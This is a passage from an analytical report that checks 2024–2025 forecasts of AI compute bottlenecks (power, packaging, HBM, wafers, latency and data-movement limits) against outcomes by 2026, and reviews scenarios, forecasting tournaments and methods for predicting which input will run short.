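Because AI gets only the power that other uses leave, a small change in total growth has a large effect on how much AI gets. At 10% growth a year, AI would have about 11 GW and the largest run about 3 GW. At 20%, AI would have about 60 GW and the largest run about 15 GW. At the time, utilities and analysts were forecasting growth of 10% to 17%.

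The central estimate of supply was a third above the 6 GW needed, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. On those figures, the chance of having enough power for the run was only somewhat better than even. Yet in one passage the researchers called models of this size "very likely" to be possible, and in others "likely". The stronger wording makes sense only if companies can get more power than estimated.

### Why power came out lowest

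There was a good case that utilities could supply more power than Epoch AI's limit allowed. Epoch AI based that limit on forecasts of data-centre growth, most of which described what customers were likely to want, not the most that utilities could supply. It assumed that chip production could grow by 30% to 100% a year but data-centre power by only 10% to 30%. Power was therefore likely to come out as the tighter limit in 2030, whatever was limiting AI companies in 2024.

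The researchers knew this and called their power estimate conservative. They thought a company could get much more power if it paid for new plants and planned three to five years ahead. Building and running gas plants with carbon capture for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware. By 2030 the figure would be about 40%, because computing power per dollar was improving faster than computing power per watt. They also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, since the power industry is less concentrated and the United States had added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. But slow grid connections, slow work on transmission lines, and the cloud companies' climate pledges could limit this expansion.

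Later forecasts of demand are well above the 90 GW limit that Epoch AI assumed. Berkeley Lab's central forecast for 2030, for example, implies about 148 GW. AI's own power use has also grown quickly. The 2024 estimate put AI data centres in North America at 3 GW at the end of 2023. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. If most of that was in the United States, AI there was probably well on the way to the 30 GW expected for 2030.

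This weakens the argument for ranking power first, which rested on a supply estimate that now looks too low. Power could still be scarce in 2030, because AI companies may want far more than 30 GW.

### The claims about chips

Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the two near-term limits on the supply of AI chips. Both were in short supply in August 2024, and packaging had been for about a year, so this was more a correct description than a forecast. Epoch AI also expected both to keep limiting production for the next few years. That was right for 2025, when HBM replaced packaging as the main limit.

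The forecasters were less accurate about how quickly suppliers would expand. They cited TSMC's plan to increase packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, from a projected 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. That growth would give 84,000 to 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, about a third below the latest estimates of 120,000 to 140,000. Some of the error came from the starting point, since TSMC had reached 35,000 to 40,000 by the end of 2024, but most came from the growth rate, which was closer to 86% a year. That was still within the model's range of 30% to 100%.

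The researchers thought wafers were "not likely to be the primary limiting factor", because AI used so few of them. A wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies, so the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would need about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's yearly 5 nm capacity. In their model, the researchers assumed that AI would take about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030.

They called it plausible that AI chips would come to dominate the leading-edge processes, but left this out of their main forecast. Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023, and Nvidia's high profit margins might let it outbid Apple and Qualcomm in the same way. Their growth rates made this a serious possibility. If AI chip output doubled every year while wafer output grew by 20%, AI's share would rise from 5% to 64% in five years. At the slow end, with AI chip output growing by 30% a year and wafer output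 by 5%, it would reach only about 15%.

SemiAnalysis estimates that by 2026 AI was taking well over half of TSMC's 3 nm wafers. The 20% assumption may still prove about right for all leading-edge wafers combined, since AI took only about 10% of them in 2025. But it didn't account for AI chips all moving to one process at nearly the same time. A model with a separate line for each process would have been more likely to show the shortage.

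| Claim in August 2024 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Packaging and HBM were limiting chip output | Right, but both were already short |
| Packaging would grow 60% a year through 2026 | Too low; about 86% |
| HBM demand would grow 60% a year (SK Hynix's projection) | Too low so far; sales grew 94% in 2025 |
| Wafers would not be the main limit in the immediate future | Right for 2025, probably wrong for 2026 |
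| AI chip production would grow 30–100% a year | Right so far; about 74% |

The last outcome is inferred from computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If chip performance improved by 44% a year, as the 2024 model assumed, the number of chips added each quarter grew by about 74% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.44 = 1.74). The model was therefore about right on total chip output, although it did not predict the shortage of 3 nm wafers.

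### The latency wall

The fourth limit, which researchers call the latency wall, arises because some steps in training must happen in order. Chips can process many tokens in a batch of training data at once, but each layer has to wait for the one before it, and each batch has to wait until the model has learned from the previous one. Each step takes at least a few millionths of a second, however many chips the developer owns, so a run with enough steps cannot finish in time.

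Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) gives a simple version of the calculation:

shortest possible training time = 4 × layers × delay per step × (tokens ÷ tokens per batch)

The 4 stands for two matrix multiplications per layer, each done once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, one batch takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 1.8 billion batches. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 7,300 trillion tokens, enough for a model with about 365 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips could not make a larger run fit into three months.

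The result is very sensitive to batch size. Doubling the batch doubles the number of tokens that can be processed in the available time, which also doubles the model size, so the largest run becomes four times as large. But very large batches waste computation. Each batch provides an estimate of how to improve the model, and beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding tokens makes that estimate only slightly better. Researchers have published little about how the critical batch size grows with model size.

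The August 2024 study found a similar wall, allowing nine months for training but assuming slower links between servers and many more layers. With batches fixed at 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, the wall was between 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The study's main range, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, assumes that batches grow roughly with the cube root of the model's size. Even the low end of that range is 15 times the compute of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so the wall did not affect the study's conclusion.

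### Training across several sites

The power estimate of 2 to 45 GW assumes that a company can train one model at several data centres, each with its own power supply. The sites have to combine their updates to the model after every batch, which takes time because signals have to travel between them and the links can carry only so much data per second.

The distance between data centres turned out to matter little. Epoch AI considered a fibre-optic ring of 11,000 km joining the main American data-centre regions. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round it, and combining the results of each batch takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could therefore process about 240 million batches. With 60 million tokens per batch, this would allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than anyone could power.

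The capacity of the links was a tighter limit. One of the best network switches of 2024 could carry 51.2 trillion bits a second. A model with 16 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 128 trillion bits, and combining results means sending about twice that. One switch would need 5 seconds per batch for this, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But a company can install many switches side by side, and each generation is faster. With 8 to 32 switches between each pair of sites, and the improvement expected by 2030, the limit rose to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The researchers concluded that these links would be much easier to get than the power, since laying more fibre costs little compared with a cluster worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

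### When chips start waiting for data

Another communication limit, at which chips waste much of their speed waiting for data, comes much earlier than the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled this limit in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* and put it at about 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run with the standard equipment of the time. Epoch AI's summary gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

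Developers divide a training run by giving chips different parts of each batch, different layers of the model, or different slices of the same layer. Falcon-180B's developers used all three methods. They split the batch into 64 parts, the layers into 8 groups, and each layer into 8 slices, for a total of 4,096 chips. Combining methods reduces traffic between chips because the data each method moves grows with its own number of parts, while the number of chips is the product of all three numbers.

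Under DeepMind's rule, the total arithmetic in a training run grows with the square of the number of parameters, but the arithmetic in one batch grows only roughly in proportion to that number. To finish a larger run in the same three months, a developer therefore has to split each batch among more chips and give each chip less to do. Halving every side of a chip's block of work cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data to only a quarter, so the chip has to move twice as much data for each operation. An H100 needs blocks of at least about 900 numbers on each side to run at full speed. With smaller blocks, its memory can't supply data fast enough. The network between servers imposes a similar minimum, which is usually stricter.

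Faster chips can make this worse. Epoch AI notes that the H100 had a lower efficient limit than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic had sped up more than its memory and network links.

This finding complicates the August study, which compared power, chips, data and latency but mentioned the waste from idle chips only in a footnote. The run it called feasible, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is ten times past the point where efficiency starts to fall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the share of a chip's speed in use to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A run that size would then need 22 to 32 times as many chips as one at the threshold, or two to three times as many as it would without the waste. Slow networks could therefore cause a shortage of chips and power, which a model that treats each input separately would not capture.

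Developers already had ways to postpone the problem. According to the paper, specialised high-bandwidth networks on sale in 2024 would raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP, beyond the run that Epoch AI considered. Larger batches would also raise it. Another team had just published measurements suggesting that the best batch size grows faster than the paper's model allows for, and their formula puts the threshold at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Delays are harder to reduce, because they have improved more slowly than any other important measure of the hardware since 2017. Even so, developers could probably pass the original threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by buying better networks.

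Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, or late 2027. Its own figures suggest a later date. The largest known run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching the threshold requires a 400-fold increase, which would take about four years at four- to fivefold growth a year.

### The revisions of 2025

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) first measured how fast the largest systems were growing, then examined whether suppliers could keep up. They collected data on 500 systems built since 2019 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened.

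| | Growth a year | Largest system, March 2025 | Extrapolated to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 2.5-fold | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 MW | 9 GW |

They then compared each requirement with what might be available. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the world's production in 2030, which looked manageable. So did $200 billion, given that OpenAI had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. But 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial site used close to that much. They therefore agreed with the 2024 report that power would be the main constraint, and expected companies to respond by splitting training between sites.

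This agreement is only partly independent, since Epoch AI researchers worked on both studies and the newer one took its range for chip production from the first. The newer study shows only that 9 GW would be hard to get at one site, and gives little evidence on whether a company could get the same amount across ten. Its data covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so some of the largest systems may be missing.

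In a 2025 joint study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, You and Owen estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW of power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP that would need about 10 GW.

| Study | Largest run or site in 2030 | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6 GW |
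| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Site with 20 million H100-equivalents | 9 GW |
| You and Owen, 2025 | Largest training run | 4–16 GW |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 | Run of 10²⁹ FLOP | About 10 GW |

The last estimate was for a training run half the size of the first, but its power requirement was two-thirds higher. A different assumption about training time can explain most of this. In 2024 the researchers expected runs to become three times as long. If run length is held constant instead, their method gives about 17 GW for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and about 8 GW for 10²⁹. By 2025 they doubted that runs would get much longer, because a model that takes too long to train can turn out worse than one started later with better chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trend towards longer runs continued, the largest would last 16 months by 2030, which is probably too long to be worthwhile.

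*AI in 2030* is also less definite about which input would limit growth. It names investment as the largest uncertainty and identifies no single input that would clearly stop growth before 2030. It says training runs above a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by then, but forecasts that the largest will reach at least several gigawatts.

According to the report, the largest training runs in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while they were under way. Epoch AI takes this to mean that training runs, which grow four- to fivefold a year, have room to outpace total capacity, which grows 2.3-fold, but the report does not dwell on when that room would run out. At fourfold growth, and with runs no longer than today's, by about the end of 2029 the largest run would use 26% of world capacity, the 2024 study's central estimate of the share one company could devote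 to a run. After that, as in Davidson's model, training could grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless runs became longer or one company gained a much larger share.

### What the counts of 2026 show

The largest sites have grown faster than the 2025 trend. Extrapolating that trend, Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest site would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus data centre had reached 760,000 by 28 May, although the two sources may count the unit slightly differently. The computing capacity of the largest site now doubles every seven months, compared with every nine in the earlier data.

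The trend had started from a single system, xAI's Colossus, which was about eight times as large as the biggest one listed nine months before. The forecast was too low because Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all built larger sites within about a year, although starting from such a jump could easily have made it too high.

The world's supply of chips also looks sufficient for the training run that Epoch AI described in 2024. That run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026 the world had just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If one company can use a fifth of the total, the world would need about 100 million. To reach that by the start of 2030, the stock would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year, far slower than the 2.3-fold growth that Epoch AI measured in 2025. A long shortage of wafers or memory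 would slow growth, but it would have to be much worse than the shortages so far to prevent the run.

Two American data centres could provide an earlier test of the data-movement limit. According to Epoch AI, QTS Cedar Rapids is due to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. At 40% of peak speed, either could complete about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. If a developer trains one model on a whole site of that size without a large loss of efficiency, better networks or larger batches will have moved the limit, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought possible. If developers instead divide such sites between smaller jobs, it will be harder for outsiders to tell why, since the developers may have better uses for the chips.

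## Scenarios, forecasting tournaments and surveys

Epoch AI's models compared the supply of each input with what a training run would need. Other forecasters have relied more on judgement. Some wrote detailed scenarios of how the next few years might go, while others combined numerical forecasts from many people. Two widely read scenarios, from 2024 and 2025, were nearly right about total chips and power but did not predict that wafers would run short in 2026. Tournaments have almost no track record on physical inputs because hardly anyone asked about them.

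### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* estimates how much hardware the industry would need if recent growth continued. He assumed that the largest training cluster would grow about threefold a year and that global AI investment would double each year.

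| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Its power | World AI investment | AI's power worldwide, relative to US electricity production | AI chips, relative to TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% | 400% |

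These estimates were rough, but the ones for physical quantities in 2026 were mostly about right. Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, and at the recent rate of growth the largest site would pass a million before the end of the year.

Aschenbrenner's power figure compared AI's worldwide demand with American electricity production. Five per cent of that production is an average of about 24 GW, which fits Epoch AI's finding that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026. The figure looks too high if it is misread as a forecast for the United States alone. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports that all American data centres together used only about 4.5% of the country's electricity in mid-2026.

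Aschenbrenner's wafer figure was also roughly right. He put TSMC's capacity at about 400,000 leading-edge wafers a month, including the older 7 nm process, so a quarter of a year's output is 1.2 million wafers. SemiAnalysis expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, which is also about 1.2 million. The comparison is loose because SemiAnalysis counts more kinds of chip and leaves out AI chips still made at 5 nm. Aschenbrenner expected AI to use about this many wafers and still thought chips would be "a smaller constraint than power".

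### Why he expected power to run out first

Aschenbrenner ranked power first because phones use many advanced chips but little electricity. Phones took close to half of leading-edge chips, but their processors are idle for most of the day, while AI chips run almost continuously. If TSMC used all its leading-edge wafers for AI, at 35 H100s per wafer, it would make 168 million chips a year. At Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 kW each, one year's chips would need 168 GW, more than a third of average American power generation. As long as AI companies can keep taking wafers from phone makers, power should run short before wafers do.

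This argument fails if AI companies need wafers from one process faster than other customers give them up, as happened in 2026. It may still prove right later in the decade, once TSMC's new factories open.

In the chapter, Aschenbrenner wrote that power "has become the binding constraint" for clusters of 1 GW and above, and that packaging and HBM would be the main near-term limit on making more GPUs. Both could be true, since the first claim is about single sites and the second is about the world's GPU output. He also noted that power would be much easier to find if developers could spread a training run over many sites.

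The claim about packaging and HBM was correct for total output, though packaging had been short for about a year by then. The claim about power was probably a false alarm through 2026. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts it as a success because it came about six months before similar figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and later became the industry consensus. But agreement among forecasters doesn't show that a forecast came true, and not everyone agreed in 2026. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress", but the founder of SemiAnalysis said in March 2026 that the bottleneck might be returning to chip manufacturing and that power was not the final limit, according to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026).

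Aschenbrenner thought that American natural gas could solve the power problem, even for a 100 GW cluster. He estimated that this would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months, and about $100 billion of power plants, which would take about two years to build. He recognised that turbines would be harder to get than gas, but did not estimate how long they would take to arrive. Dubach reports that lead times for the largest turbines later reached six years. The two-year estimate may be right for construction alone, but a developer who relied on it would have finished years late.

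Aschenbrenner's most useful warning was about TSMC. He suggested that the biggest obstacle might be "TSMC not even trying", because the company expected AI to grow by only 50% a year. TSMC's capital spending was flat in 2024, and its wafers ran short in 2026. A factory started in June 2024, when he published the warning, would have opened between mid-2026 and mid-2027, early enough to shorten the shortage but not to prevent it. However, he didn't date the warning, and he put it in brackets after several pages on power.

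### The compute forecast behind "AI 2027"

In the scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) estimated the hardware available in this scenario in *Compute Forecast*. He expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow about 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher chip production a factor of 1.65.

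Dean estimated the production figure by looking at wafers, packaging and HBM. Suppliers had announced growth of about 1.6-fold a year for packaging and HBM. They had also expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean assumed they would beat their plans and double capacity each year. He then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which left about 1.65-fold a year.

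| Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 18 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 | Just over 15 million in January 2026 |
| AI chip production would grow 65% a year | About 74% |
| Packaging capacity would double each year, before the adjustment | 1.9-fold in 2025, and about the same expected for 2026 |
| HBM production would double each year, before the adjustment | Sales grew 94% in 2025 |
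| Packaging and HBM would limit chip output through 2027 | Right about HBM in 2025; packaging eased that year but was tight again in 2026 |
| Wafers were "very unlikely" to limit output for three years | Probably wrong from early 2026 |

Dean's growth rates were better than the suppliers' own. Someone who used them in 2025 could have predicted global AI chip production in 2026 fairly well, but would have expected no trouble getting wafers.

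Dean's wafer estimate combined TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes, although he knew that Nvidia would probably move to 3 nm with its next generation of chips. AI had used at most 3% of the two processes' output in 2023. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need at most about 40% of existing capacity by 2027. He expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year, but only after 2027.

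Separating the two processes would not have been enough to reveal the shortage. Dean forecast 16 million H100-sized chips for 2026. At his figure of 28 working chips per wafer, these would need about 570,000 wafers, a little under 30% of TSMC's 3 nm output that year. SemiAnalysis's estimate was twice as high, partly because it included the server processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need. To foresee the shortage, a forecaster would also have had to count those chips and estimate how much 3 nm capacity phone makers would give up.

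Dean calculated AI's electricity demand from chip production, multiplying the number of chips by the power each would draw. He got about 60 GW worldwide at the end of 2027, including 50 GW in the United States. He did not check whether utilities could supply that much, so he could not have predicted a power shortage this way. A few months later, EPRI and Epoch AI put American AI demand at 5 GW and thought it could pass 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. If their forecast is more accurate, American demand will reach 50 GW two to three years later than Dean predicted, whether because of power or chips.

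In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had trained a model using more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Dean, however, had forecast a run four times the size of the previous one by early 2026. The largest run could stop growing while the supply of chips kept increasing, as happened between 2018 and 2021.

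### How much credit the scenarios deserve

People check *Situational Awareness* and "AI 2027" because they are famous, and they became famous partly because events seemed to match them. Scenarios that named the wrong bottleneck are checked less often. If seven writers had each picked a different bottleneck in 2024, one of them would probably have been right, and readers would remember that one.

Reviewers also choose which claims to grade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the main predictions in the essay *Situational Awareness*. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and the rest open or too early to judge. Such broad grades are reasonable for an essay about the future of AI, but they don't help much in judging whether anyone should have bought turbines or memory.

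The overall grade also depends on how reviewers combine the grades for each prediction. The AI Futures Project reported that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing, where the scenario did well. The group preferred the lower figure because it thought computing was a less important sign of progress than what AI could do.

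Publishing a fixed list of predictions every year and grading all of them leaves less room to pick out the successes. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, graded its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Neither scenario has a comparable record over several years, so it is hard to tell how much of their success in predicting totals was skill.

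### What tournaments found about computing

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and are scored, and usually rewarded, for accuracy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned one on AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting website. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had been resolved, each with 25 to 100 forecasters. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed those 69 and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing.

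The computing result is weak evidence about AI chips. One measure was the total capacity of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of those machines run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs. The forecasts were also not very accurate in general. They scored 0.70 on average, against 2.17 for comparable questions across the site, on a scale where treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters.

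In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked a more relevant question: how much would developers spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050? Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on various risks. Participants who argued for low forecasts expected the largest experiment to cost less than $40 million by the end of 2024 and less than $110 million by the end of 2030.

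OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. Even $50 million, the lower estimate for its final run, was more than these forecasters expected for 2024. They could not have known about GPT-4's cost, but their reasons would have kept the forecast low anyway:

- Training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.
- Recent growth in spending could not last much longer, and large companies were cutting costs.
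- Cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size.
- A shortage of text would keep language models small.

As the last reason shows, forecasters who wrongly predict a shortage of one input can miss a shortage of another. A forecaster who expected a lack of data to hold models back would also have expected developers to buy fewer chips, and so to need less packaging and memory.

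Discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate. Their initial forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters', but they lowered them after hearing the arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Hadshar found that by 2023 the superforecasters' spending forecast already looked less accurate than the one in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, even though the superforecasters made theirs two years later and for an earlier date.

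Superforecasters did poorly on this one question, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about as well as experts overall. The tournament had 172 questions on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

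### Low forecasts of demand

Later forecasters also underestimated AI revenue. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began a survey about 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their AI careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for two difficult benchmarks were almost exactly right. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

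Epoch AI found that an outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Revenue forecasts for the next year were also too low. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027", one of the most aggressive scenarios, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

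Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Aschenbrenner thought one large company could plausibly reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, but only the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached that figure.

A forecast that underestimates demand can miss a shortage even if it predicts supply perfectly. Suppose suppliers can make 5 million AI chips next year. A forecaster who expects buyers to want 4 million will predict a surplus of 1 million. If buyers want 8 million, there will be a shortage of 3 million.

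Revenue is only a rough guide to demand for chips, because cloud companies order hardware well before they earn anything from it. Investment is a better guide, and the scenarios forecast much more of it than the tournaments did. Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and Dean expected about $600 billion. Both scenarios missed the wafer shortage even though they assumed very high demand. A better demand forecast would have helped the tournaments' forecasters predict a shortage, but not identify what would run short.

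### The questions nobody asked

None of these tournaments and surveys is known to have asked about packaging, memory, turbines or grid connections before they ran short.

| Tournament or survey | What it asked about computing or its buyers |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, commissioned in 2019 | GPU performance per dollar, total supercomputer capacity, company values |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Price of computing, cost of the largest experiment, training efficiency |
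| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies |

The count includes all 11 questions in the AI Digest survey, which covered benchmarks, risks, revenue and public opinion. For the Metaculus tournament, it is based on the four categories that Open Philanthropy lists, and for the persuasion tournament, on the three questions about computing that Hadshar compares with Cotra's model. Users of open forecasting sites have posted many other questions, and someone may have posted one about HBM in 2023, but if so, it did not become part of any well-known assessment.

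Nobody asked crowds to forecast the packaging shortage, so it would be wrong to say they failed to foresee it. Their poor forecasts of training costs are only weak evidence of how they would have done. A tournament can improve the answer to a question, but someone has to suspect that an input matters before asking about it, and in 2022 few people outside the chip industry had heard of CoWoS packaging.

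The organisers' aims also affected what they asked. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and had them look for questions whose answers would most change their minds. A year's delay in chip packaging would hardly change anyone's view of whether AI threatens humanity. Organisers also need a published number to settle each question, so benchmark scores are easier to ask about than TSMC's packaging capacity, which outsiders can only estimate.

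Recent questions come closer to covering physical inputs, though they still mostly concern totals. LEAP, a panel of AI experts and other forecasters, has asked what share of American electricity AI will use in 2027, 2030 and 2040. A low share in 2027 could mean that utilities could not supply more power, or that TSMC could not make enough chips to use it.

In December 2025, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2025) asked what the largest planned capacity would be, as of 18 December 2026, among announced American data centres due for completion by 2030. When the question opened, the largest was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which the company planned to expand to 3,328 MW by 2027. The possible answers range from less than 3,000 MW to 6,000 MW or more, and Epoch AI's public data on planned sites will settle the question. A company can announce a 6,000 MW site without having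 a grid connection or any turbines on order, so a turbine maker could use a correct forecast only as a sign of what customers hope to build.

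## Methods for forecasting which input will bind next

Forecasters can decide which inputs to ask about with the help of five simple methods, based on lead times, suppliers' investment, AI's share of each input, prices and contracts, and the chance that there will be enough of every input at once. A fair test of these methods uses what people knew before a shortage. One useful record is TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), from 20 July 2023, when packaging was short but wafers were not.

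### Lead times and the slowest input

After a sudden rise in demand, the shortage moves towards the inputs with the longest lead times. Suppose four inputs can each support 130 AI chips a month, and demand jumps from 100 to 200. All four suppliers start to expand on the same day. The first finishes after 18 months, but output stays at 130 because the other three inputs still limit it. Output reaches 200 only when the slowest supplier finishes.

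C.C. Wei of TSMC says that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, according to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026), an essay by a venture capitalist, gives figures for transformers and turbines. The packaging figure below is TSMC's July 2023 estimate of how long it would need to catch up with demand. The transmission line figure is the one Anthropic used in 2025.

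| Input | Time to add supply |
|---|---|
| Packaging lines | About 18 months |
| Memory plants | Probably 2–3 years, then a ramp-up |
| Chip factories | 2–3 years, then 1–2 years to ramp up |
| Large transformers | Nearly 3 years |
| Gas turbines | More than 3 years, with the main makers sold out through 2029 |
| Transmission lines | More than 10 years on average |

The figure for memory plants is an inference. Chiam and colleagues report that memory makers, like TSMC, lack cleanroom space, so their new buildings probably take about as long as TSMC's. The turbine figure is mostly time spent waiting behind earlier orders. These waits grow during a boom, so a forecaster who uses lead times from a calm market will expect shortages to end too soon.

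In July 2023 Wei told investors that TSMC could make enough AI dies, but that packaging would stay tight until about the end of 2024. Someone who ranked inputs by lead time would have expected packaging to ease first, leaving memory and wafers as the limit, and then power. That forecast was roughly right up to 2026, although packaging became tight again that year. They would also have seen that TSMC had to start building in 2023 to have many more wafers in 2026.

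But the ranking gives no dates, and transmission lines would have been at the top from the beginning. A long lead time causes no shortage while there is spare supply. It is more useful to compare how long AI takes to use up the spare supply with how long suppliers take to add more. Packaging had no spare supply in 2023, so it ran short despite its short lead time, while wafers had about three years' worth.

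### Investment gaps

If buyers double their spending every year while a supplier's capital spending stays flat, the supplier will eventually fall behind. By this test, wafers looked like a problem early. On TSMC's July 2023 earnings call, its finance chief said the company would spend towards the lower end of its $32 billion to $36 billion range. TSMC's capital spending then stayed flat through 2024, while cloud companies sharply increased theirs. A warning in early 2024 would have come in time to shorten the wafer shortage.

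The method flags too many inputs as bottlenecks. Hardly any industry was doubling its investment every year, so the same comparison would have pointed to power plants, transformers and fibre-optic cable. The method also ignores how much of a supplier's output goes to AI. The extra output a supplier needs is roughly AI's share of its sales multiplied by the growth in AI demand. In mid-2023 AI processors brought in about 6% of TSMC's revenue, so a doubling of AI demand required only about 6% more output. TSMC could easily manage that, because demand for phones and PCs was weak and it expected its total revenue to fall by about 10%.

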